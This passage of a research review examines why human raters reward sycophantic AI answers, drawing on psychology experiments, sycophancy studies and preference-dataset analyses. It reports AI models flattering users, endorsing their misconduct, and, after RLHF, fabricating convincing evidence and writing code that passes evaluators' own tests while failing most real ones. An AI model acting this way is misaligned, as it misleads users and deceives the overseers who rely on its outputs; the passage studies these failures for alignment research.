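That is fairly direct evidence that wishes can affect belief, but people rarely receive real information in the form "your guess is too low". Experiments that compare how people respond to good and bad news under known odds have also given mixed results. Little and Nunnari therefore used realistic material and varied only its order. A rational reader should reach the same conclusion from the same information in any order. But if a party's endorsement creates a wish, people who see it first should read the rest in a more partisan way.

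The test used US ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants saw an endorsement, and some also saw reasons for or against the measure. An endorsement from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a favorable reason did. Participants also rated reasons that fit their prior views as more persuasive, as in the older experiments. But the endorsement had no more effect when it came first, so there was no sign of motivated reasoning. Party loyalty clearly influenced participants, apparently because they took the endorsement as information.

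In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party labels and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading the background material and others afterward. Among those who learned it afterward, people arguing in favor were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against it. Among those who learned it before, the difference was nearly 12 percent. Knowing which side they had to defend seems to have changed how participants read the facts. Beliefs recorded partway through the reading suggest that this accounts for about half of the effect of learning one's side first, although the researchers devised that analysis after seeing the data.

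The null result for parties may partly reflect the choice of propositions, which were not the most divisive ones available, but it fits with other recent work. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier research doesn't justify claims of pervasive or inevitable partisan motivated reasoning. In *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023) ran four preregistered experiments with 2,423 people. They separately measured how well people tell true claims from false ones and how much more readily people accept claims that suit their side. Participants showed clear partisan bias, but Gawronski told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the team found very little evidence that wishful thinking caused it. He attributed the bias to overconfidence and a failure to recognize the limits of one's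 knowledge.

On this evidence, wanting a claim to be true can change belief in it, but prior belief and misplaced confidence probably account for much of what the classic experiments measured. When a rater sincerely marks a false answer as true, agreement with the rater's existing beliefs is therefore a better first explanation than desire. Designers should then worry more about gaps in their raters' knowledge than about their raters' hopes.

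### Judging a headline and sharing it

None of this concerns the rater who knows an answer is false and picks it anyway. The most relevant experiments for that case ask different questions about the same item. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines taken from social media, half true and half false. Half favored Democrats and half favored Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing it.

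| Question | True headlines minus false headlines | Politically friendly minus unfriendly headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | 55.9 points | 10.1 points |
| Would you consider sharing it? | 5.9 points | 19.3 points |

Measured by differences in the percentage of "yes" answers, truth mattered over five times as much as politics when people judged accuracy, while politics mattered over three times as much as truth when they considered sharing. One false headline reported the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7 percent of Republicans asked about its accuracy thought it was accurate, but 51.1 percent of those asked about sharing said they would consider sharing it. An analyst who took the sharing answers for beliefs would have badly misjudged what these people thought.

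The difference may have come from the wording of the questions rather than their subject. The accuracy question asked about a "claim" and began "To the best of your knowledge", while the sharing question asked whether people "would consider" sharing a "story". In *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, Bell and Buchner (2024) asked each question in both wordings, in three experiments with 451, 595 and 610 people in Germany and Britain. The statements covered subjects such as medicine and the environment, and included a false one blaming vaccinations for sudden infant death.

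People distinguished true items from false ones better when asked about accuracy than when asked about sharing, whichever wording they saw. The wording made no significant difference to this ability when the question was about accuracy, but when it was about sharing, the phrase "to the best of your knowledge" and the word "claim" improved it in all three experiments. People asked what they would do with an item have to decide how much truth should count, so small cues can change their answers. Raters asked "Which response is better?" have to make the same decision.

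Even a robust accuracy question isn't perfectly neutral. In Bell and Buchner's first experiment, asking whether a story "could be accurate" raised their index of how readily people say yes when unsure from 0.41 to 0.59. That shift is probably acceptable for comparing two answers if both get the same question, but it is a problem for designers who want to read a rating as a probability.

### Neglecting truth without meaning to

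The people in the headline experiments seemed to care about truth. When Pennycook and colleagues asked them how important it is to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important". The researchers therefore considered three explanations for sharing false news. People may be confused about what is true, they may value other things more than truth, or they may care about truth but not think about it when they share.

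To estimate the size of each, the researchers recruited another 710 people and asked some of them to judge each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. They attributed the resulting drop in willingness to share false headlines to inattention. Of the false headlines people would still share, those they believed counted as confusion and those they disbelieved counted as preference. By this measure, inattention explained 51 percent of the willingness to share false headlines, confusion 33 percent and preference 16 percent. The inattention figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 38 to 62 percent. It may also be somewhat high, because people who have just called a headline false may be embarrassed to say they would share it.

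In chat ratings, Ruth's case is an example of confusion and Colin's is an example of preference. The agreeing answer might also win because of inattention, when the rater could have spotted the error but never considered whether the answer was true. A separate question about truth would help this rater most, since it would prompt a judgment they could already make.

Reminders about accuracy help less. In several of their experiments, Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the accuracy of a single nonpolitical headline before they decided what to share. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022) pools experiments with prompts of this kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.053 without a prompt. Prompts widened it by 0.038, a 72 percent increase over a very small baseline. A line about the importance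 of truth at the top of the rating instructions would probably also have a real but modest effect.

### How the liking question can spoil the truth question

People are worse at judging whether a headline is true when the same form also asks whether they would share it. Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, showed true and false headlines about politics and Covid-19 to 3,157 Americans. Some people only judged accuracy, some only considered sharing, and some did both, in either order. According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, people who answered the sharing question first were 35 percent worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people who judged accuracy alone, and those who answered it second were 18 percent worse.

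The sharing question could harm answers given before it, probably because participants worked through a series of headlines and knew after the first one that the question was coming. If so, putting the truth question above the liking question on each screen would reduce the interference without removing it.

The cause of the interference also matters. People might adjust their accuracy judgments to be consistent with what they want to share, which would be like the leak in the earlier model, where liking an answer raises its reported credence. Alternatively, thinking about sharing might distract them and make their judgments noisier. In *Social media*, a commentary on the experiment, Reyna (2023) says the results support distraction, because ratings of true items went down and ratings of false items went up. Reyna also points out that people's underlying ability was intact, since it showed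 when they judged only accuracy.

Distraction would be a much less serious problem than approval leaking into truth ratings. As a rough illustration, if distraction pulls every reported credence 35 percent of the way toward one half, Colin's 0.05 becomes 0.21. That still favors the correcting answer, and a stronger pull toward one half could not move it past 0.50. More raters would average out the noise, and designers could rescale the result, but neither would fix a leak. However, these experiments asked about sharing, which involves an audience, and liking an answer may affect a truth rating differently.

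In these two lines of research, asking about accuracy first makes people more careful about what they share, while asking about sharing makes them worse at judging accuracy. A cautious design would therefore have raters answer all the truth questions in one session and the liking questions in a later one, or give the two kinds of question to separate groups. Separate groups should give the cleanest truth ratings, and their averages are enough to train two reward models, but researchers couldn't tell whether the people who liked a false answer were the same people who believed it.

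### From political headlines to a stranger's chat

The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to paid raters. Political headlines involve loyalties that people have held for years, while a rater reading about a stranger's cold usually has nothing comparable at stake. If identity drives motivated reasoning, as Hutmacher and colleagues suggest, most rating work should involve less of it. It could return when a chat concerns religion, vaccination or the rater's own diet, and author-coupled labeling also gives raters a personal interest in being right. Prior beliefs affect judgments even without a personal stake, so the self-agreement problem is no smaller for paid raters.

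Sharing also differs from rating in having an audience. Someone may share a headline to amuse friends or show which side they are on, and some survey answers are also given for such reasons, which is called expressive responding. A paid rater works for an employer, and is more likely to be distracted from the truth by trying to finish quickly, match other raters or guess what the company wants. These concerns may distract a rater just as much, but they needn't favor agreement with the user.

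The headlines were also unusually easy to judge. Pennycook and colleagues used entirely false stories, and Bell and Buchner chose the 20 true and 20 false statements that people had classified most accurately out of 100. Ordinary people judge such material very well when asked directly. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022) reports that the average judgment of a small group of laypeople can agree with professional fact-checkers as closely as the fact-checkers agree with each other. A chat answer can be harder to judge because it may contain a dozen claims, most of them true, and one wrong drug dose. Asking a rater whether the answer is true can direct attention to the dose, but it doesn't tell the rater what the correct dose is.

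Unlike readers of headlines, raters of chat answers may also have to defend a choice. Little and Nunnari found their clearest evidence of biased reading among people who knew which side they had to argue. Raters also have a side to argue when a form asks them to pick an answer and then justify it, or when they have spent ten messages disputing the assistant's advice. It would be safer to record their credence before they start justifying or disputing anything.

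## Experiments on how people judge AI answers

In other experiments, people have judged AI answers to a stranger's question, as in most paid rating work, and AI answers about their own behavior or politics. With the second kind, it is hardest to tell whether people believe an answer or only like it.

### Correcting a stranger's misconception

In an early test, part of a 2023 study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. About half of the misconceptions came from a public test of truthfulness and a podcast that debunks health fads. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them.

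Each misconception had three possible replies. A bare correction, written by a person, only told the user they were wrong. A fuller correction also explained why. The third reply agreed with the user as convincingly as possible, and the researchers chose it by best-of-N sampling from 4,096 agreeing replies.

Crowdworkers then chose between the agreeing reply and the fuller correction, with five people judging each pair. These raters were not the misinformed user, and they could not use the internet or other fact-checking tools. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

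The difficulty levels were based on estimates by Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, of how likely each statement was to be true. The easiest level includes the claims that climate change is a hoax and that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest includes the claims that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and that a probability density can never exceed one. People did worse on the hardest claims, which suggests that they either shared the misconception or found the argument for it persuasive, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

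How much raters liked a reply may also have contributed, since liking can settle the choice when a rater is unsure. An agreeing reply that was slightly friendlier could therefore win on hard items and lose on easy ones, even if raters liked it equally on both. But nobody was flattering these raters, so their mistakes are much better evidence that people struggle to spot a well-argued falsehood than that they enjoy being agreed with.

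Sharma and colleagues also scored the replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2. The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction 95 percent of the time. The fuller correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45 percent of the time. Much of the 95 percent probably reflects a preference for detail, since the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 arguments and the bare correction contained no argument. The 45 percent partly reflects how the researchers defined difficulty. The hardest misconceptions are the ones Claude 2 was most inclined to call true, and its reward model may have learned the same errors.

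The researchers acknowledge that some of the items they list as errors may be true. The hardest level includes the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, which a reasonable rater might defend. The researchers describe the dataset as a proof of concept and recommend a larger one with more thorough fact-checking.

### Answers trained to look right

The agreeing replies in that experiment were designed to be persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training produces persuasive wrong answers without anyone asking for them. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks and had people evaluate the models' output from before and after RLHF.

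In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

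The researchers used two reward models for the passages. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

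| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was barely more accurate. In the worst case, they were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the models were trained and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

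The evaluators' comments help explain their mistakes. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In a question about open-access publishing, the model supported a wrong answer with fabricated economic figures, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

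This experiment comes closest to isolating persuasion, one of the five ways a false answer can win. The evaluators had no personal stake, were asked only about correctness, and were paid for accuracy, so they had little reason to favor an answer because they liked it or thought a user would. A separate truth question wouldn't have helped, because they were already answering one. More time might have helped, because most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens and the evaluators had three.

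When Wen and colleagues based the reward on the correct answers, the models became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

We can't tell how strongly the evaluators believed the wrong answers. They reported their confidence as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, but the payments for judging programs encouraged exaggeration. A correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence, a wrong one paid $1, and "unsure" paid $2. An evaluator with no idea could expect $5 on average by claiming certainty but only $2 by answering "unsure." The researchers chose these payments to discourage answers of 50 percent, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities.

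### Advice about one's own conduct

When people rate an AI's answer about their own behavior, agreement flatters the rater. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on this situation, with a total of 2,405 people in the United States.

They first compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, quotes a model's reply to someone who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model attributed the deception to "a genuine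 desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute adapted from the forum. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of chat with an AI set up either to affirm them or not to. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation in points on a seven-point scale.

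| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source label varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also had more trust in the affirming AI's ability and integrity. These ratings could reflect either belief or approval. A person who now thinks they behaved well will sincerely consider a reply that agrees with them better advice, while another may still feel guilty but enjoy the support. There is also no reference answer to check the ratings against, as there is for a program.

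The first two experiments partly narrow this down. In the first, Cheng and colleagues wrote both kinds of reply in a warm, humanlike style and in a neutral, machinelike one. The style did not significantly change how right people felt or how they rated the replies' quality, so people were apparently responding to the verdict rather than the tone. For personal advice, then, showing raters an equally warm correction looks like a less promising remedy. It may still work for questions about antibiotics, because learning that a tablet won't help is less painful than learning that you treated a friend badly.

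In the second experiment, participants read the same replies but were told that either a person or an AI had written them. They rated the replies lower for quality and trust when they were attributed to an AI, but the AI label did not detectably weaken the replies' influence: affirmation changed participants' view of their own conduct by about as much in both cases. A low rating therefore doesn't show that an answer failed to persuade the rater.

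It is harder to tell whether people came to feel right because they wanted to. If that were the main reason, we would expect affirmation to have more effect in real conflicts, the only ones in which people had anything personal at stake. Instead, its effect was about half as large as in the first set of imagined conflicts. But people know far more about their own disputes than about a short written scenario, which should make their views harder to change, so I would not rely much on this comparison.

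The experiments also compared approval of the user's actions only with disapproval, so they don't show whether people liked being affirmed, disliked being criticized, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as affirming. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which reports five studies with 3,075 participants. They compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side, and two of the studies also included an AI that challenged users. They report that sycophantic AI immediately provided emotional and esteem support, which a person can value whether or not the AI's verdict is right.

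People can value praise they don't believe. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) reviews earlier research and notes that flattery from a computer improves people's mood and their evaluations of the computer, even when they recognize that the feedback is insincere or inaccurate.

### Why agreement looks unbiased

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans chatted with a version of GPT-4o in the first experiment. The researchers instructed one group's chatbot to validate participants' views on gun control and another's to question them, and gave a third group's chatbot no special instructions. A control group talked about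 cats and dogs. Participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the chat.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and 4.0 points more certain. The challenging chatbot made them 2.3 points less extreme, and the chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. These changes are small, but they came from a single short conversation.

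Participants preferred the agreeing chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that participants often described affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A rating form that asks whether an answer is balanced could therefore reward agreement as much as one that asks whether the rater likes it.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts supporting the user's view or the opposing one, while others validated or disagreed without giving facts. One-sided facts accounted for the effect on extremity, and validation accounted for the effect on enjoyment. Iyer reports that when the chatbots gave no facts, agreeing and disagreeing ones did not differ in their effect on extremity.

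Belief and approval responded to different features of the conversation, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure them separately. The result also suggests that removing praise from an answer would make it less enjoyable but no less misleading, since an answer without praise can still list only the evidence the user wanted.

An answer that affirms whatever the user asks about can mislead people who have no wish to believe it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter, and is likely to get an affirming response either way. Suppose the user has a credence of 0.60 that movies are getting longer, and the chatbot offers three supporting facts. If the user thinks each fact is twice as likely to turn up when the claim is true, and treats the facts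 as independent, the odds rise from 1.5 to 12, which is a credence of 0.92. But if the chatbot would have found three supporting facts for either claim, the user is mistaken about how it selects facts. In that case the facts are not evidence, and the credence should have stayed at 0.60.

A similar explanation may account for the judgments of bias. Someone who is confident in their views on gun control has some reason to think a chatbot that agrees with them is well informed, by the same Bayesian reasoning that led Ruth to trust a study matching her views. These experiments are therefore at least as good evidence for persuasion and self-agreement as for motivated reasoning.

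### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

In the experiments so far, each rater had a reason for their choice, even if the researchers couldn't identify it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a technique called choice blindness to test how well raters know their own choices. In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other one. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and they often gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had actually rejected.

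Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's public preference data. After some choices, Wu showed participants their chosen answer on a new page and asked them to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading identifying it as the participant's choice.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent). In one case, the two answers explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that connected the name with the planet Venus, then saw the other answer in its place, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

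The 91 percent figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not the answer they had selected, so anyone who noticed but said nothing was counted as having missed it. Some justifications described the answer the person had originally chosen, and 40 percent of participants showed some form of awareness. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterward.

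Wu argues that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. The swaps alone don't show that the original labels were wrong, because the swaps happened after the choice and rating companies don't normally swap answers. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels only 56 percent of the time, which is more direct evidence that the labels are unstable, since guessing would give 50 percent. When Anthropic made the dataset, its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63 percent of the time.

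The experiment casts doubt on asking raters why they chose an answer as an easy way to separate belief from approval. A person who can call a rejected answer accurate could also say that accuracy was why they chose an answer that agreed with them, when they mainly liked its tone. A truth question asked after the choice could have the same problem, especially if the form reminds raters which answer they picked.

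Unstable labels can also be hard to detect after training. When Wu randomly reversed 10 percent of the labels in a training set, the smaller of two reward models became only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's choices. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward differences, where raters are probably least sure of their preferences, nearly destroyed what the models had learned. Reversing the 30 percent with the largest differences left most of it intact.

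### Whether raters notice the flattery

Batzner and colleagues argue that research on sycophancy has mostly left people out. They found that researchers usually test for it by giving the user a persona, asking the model whether it is sure, planting misleading words in a question, misleading the model about an image, or having another language model grade the answers. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Only one used human raters, and it asked them about the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues suggest that studies that don't measure perceived sycophancy should use a term like "agreeableness bias" instead.

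This recommendation makes sense if sycophancy means appearing to seek someone's favor. It works less well for the behavioral definition, under which an answer that endorses a false belief is sycophantic even if every reader thinks it is honest. If people see agreeing chatbots as unbiased, a measure based only on their perceptions would miss some of the most effective flattery. Perceptions still matter for choosing a remedy, because a rater who recognizes flattery and rewards it anyway may need different instructions, while one who doesn't recognize it needs better information.

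*The Social Sycophancy Scale* measures these perceptions with a three-part questionnaire. Across four studies, models instructed to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three parts. Excitement scores were associated with favorable impressions of the AI, but obsequiousness scores were not. If raters reward enthusiasm and dislike groveling, training on their ratings could remove the flattery that bothers people while leaving the kind they enjoy.

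### What raters believed beforehand

Only one of the main experiments recorded anything like a credence before reading, which is needed to tell self-agreement from persuasion.

| Experiment | Belief before reading | Belief after reading | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Not recorded | Not recorded | Choice between replies |
| Wen and colleagues | Not recorded | Confidence that the output is correct | Not recorded |
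| Cheng and colleagues | Not recorded | How right participants felt | Quality, trust and likelihood of returning |
| Rathje and colleagues | Attitude and certainty | Attitude and certainty | Enjoyment and preference |
| Wu | Not recorded | Not recorded | Choice between answers |

The gap matters more in some designs than in others. Wen's evaluators could hardly have had an opinion about a program they had never seen. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to conditions, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs on average, and the difference afterward is a fair estimate of the answer's effect. But that comparison doesn't show who changed their minds, or whether they were the ones who rated the affirming reply highly. Even Rathje's measure isn't quite a credence, because support for gun control depends on values as well as facts.

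The misconception experiment would be the easiest to improve. Researchers could ask raters how likely it is that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, show them the two replies, and then ask again, as well as asking which reply they liked more. People who have just written down a number may be reluctant to change it, so the researchers could hide the item in a long list of other statements and show the replies a week later. They could also ask a separate group the first question, which would avoid influencing the raters but give only an average starting belief for each misconception.

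## What existing preference datasets reward

Researchers who study public preference datasets can't ask the raters for their reasons, so they try to infer them. They label both answers in each pair for features such as tone, accuracy and agreement with the user, then look for what the chosen answers have in common.

### Working backward from choices

Sharma and colleagues did this with 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Anthropic built from its crowdworkers' choices. Claude 2 suggested features that might matter to raters, and the researchers grouped its suggestions into 23, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each feature, or whether the two were about equal. The researchers then fitted a weight to each feature:

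log-odds of choosing answer A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃

Each x is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal. Each w is the weight that best fits the raters' choices. The formula has the same form as the toy model for Ruth and Colin, but it describes the answers instead of the raters' states of mind.

With everything else equal, the strongest features raised an answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Raters favored both truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. In the mixed pair about antibiotics, these two effects oppose each other and would cancel out if their weights were equal.

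Matching the user remained one of the best predictors when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or dropped other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better. Matching the user may rank high partly because the measure combines agreement with what the user says and with what the user implies. Together, the features predicted 71.3 percent of choices in a separate set of pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

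The regression can't show whether raters rewarded agreement with false beliefs, because it gives agreement a single weight for all prompts. An answer counts as matching the user whether it tells someone who believes antibiotics cure colds that they do, or gives vegetarian recipes to someone who asked for them. The truthfulness feature is also only GPT-4's opinion. If users are usually right, answers that agree with them are more likely to be true, so where GPT-4 missed an error, the weight on agreement may partly reflect raters' preference for truth.

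### Separating users who are right from users who are wrong

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, mostly researchers at Meta, labeled the users' claims as well as the answers, which earlier work had not done. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers. The researchers kept about 42,000 examples in which the user made at least one claim.

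An AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gave each claim one of seven validity labels. A claim is valid if good evidence supports it ("The Earth orbits the Sun") and partially valid if it leaves out something important ("Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet"). It is invalid if evidence refutes it, like the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and unsupported if it lacks solid evidence, like the claim that turmeric cures arthritis. Experts disagree about contested claims, such as that remote work is more productive. Claims based on faith or values have their own label. Claims about the user's private experience, such as that their boss yelled at them, are unverifiable. An example with several claims gets the worst of their labels.

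The grader also rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale: strong challenge (0), soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation (6). The main measure, the agreeability gap, is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher minus the percentage in which it scored lower, regardless of how far apart the scores were.

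Finally, the grader flagged answers for inappropriate agreement if they failed to challenge a claim they should have challenged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this flag against human judgment. Three of them labeled 299 answers and discussed the cases where their labels conflicted. The grader matched the majority label on 92 percent of the answers, and all 24 mismatches were answers that it flagged and the majority did not. On another 99 examples, it matched the consensus of five experts 93 percent of the time.

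The agreeability scale looks less reliable. When two other AI models graded the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs, any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that the answers tied, only 54 to 61 percent of the time. With every grader, the gap was still positive in all three datasets and smallest in Community Alignment. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a real gap, but a grader that rates better-written answers as more agreeable could create a false one.

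### A small average gap

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Tie | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties in agreeability were the most common outcome in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena therefore favored agreeable answers about equally, and the gaps for those two datasets differ because one had more ties than the other.

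These averages mix users who were right with users who were wrong. The next table gives the gap, in percentage points, for several kinds of claim.

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
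| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Raters in HH-RLHF favored agreement much less when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid than when it was contested, as we would expect if they cared whether the user was right. Visitors to Chatbot Arena instead favored agreement more when the claim was invalid, and they favored agreement with invalid moral claims even more than agreement with true facts.

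In one of the researchers' examples of this category, a user's landlord ignored black mold for six months and the user's daughter became ill, so the user plans to wreck the landlord's ratings using several fake accounts. The sycophantic answer sympathizes and goes along with the plan. The better answer also sympathizes, but suggests one honest, documented review and a report to the housing authorities. An angry tenant might understandably vote for the sycophantic answer.

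The figures for single categories are less certain than the averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a category if it has more than 100 comparisons. A category with just 100 comparisons, half of them ties, would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The +23.4 would still be clearly above zero, but the −2.3 could easily be a small preference for agreement.

Community Alignment's raters didn't consistently resist false claims either. Among US raters, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. The cause of the contrast with Chatbot Arena is unclear because the datasets differ in their raters and instructions, among other things. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

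### When only one answer gets it wrong

The gap is even smaller for the inappropriate agreement flag. In HH-RLHF, the grader flagged only the preferred answer in 8.8 percent of pairs, only the rejected answer in 6.4 percent, and both or neither in 84.8 percent. The net gap was 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat these gaps as slight.

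The gaps look larger once we set aside the pairs in which both answers had the same flag value. Those pairs dilute the gap, and a reward model can't learn much about wrongful agreement from them. The remaining pairs resemble the theory's mixed pairs, although they also include answers that went along with unsupported or distorted claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted the opposite mistake, challenging a user who was right, so we can do the same calculation for it.

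| Dataset | Wins by the only answer that wrongly agrees | Wins by the only answer that wrongly challenges |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters usually rejected wrongful challenges, by almost three to one in Chatbot Arena, but were neutral or slightly favorable toward wrongful agreement. If they had recognized both mistakes and cared only about truth, they would usually have rejected both. Some of the flagged agreement was probably harmless, though, because the grader tended to flag too much.

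A 58 percent win rate can matter a good deal after training. In the earlier theoretical example, which used a 60 percent win rate, strong optimization raised agreement with false beliefs from 30 to 68 percent. However, a win rate alone doesn't determine the result.

### How honest labels can teach flattery

These datasets reward agreement most consistently when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

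Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. The users are right in 90 of them, and the raters never make a mistake, so they choose the agreeing answer 90 times and the correcting answer 10 times. A reward model that uses only whether an answer agrees can predict 90 percent of these labels by scoring every agreeing answer higher by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. It then gives the same bonus to the agreeing answer about antibiotics, although no rater rewarded agreement with a false belief. The mixed-pair statistic would not reveal this, because the raters favored correction in every mixed pair.

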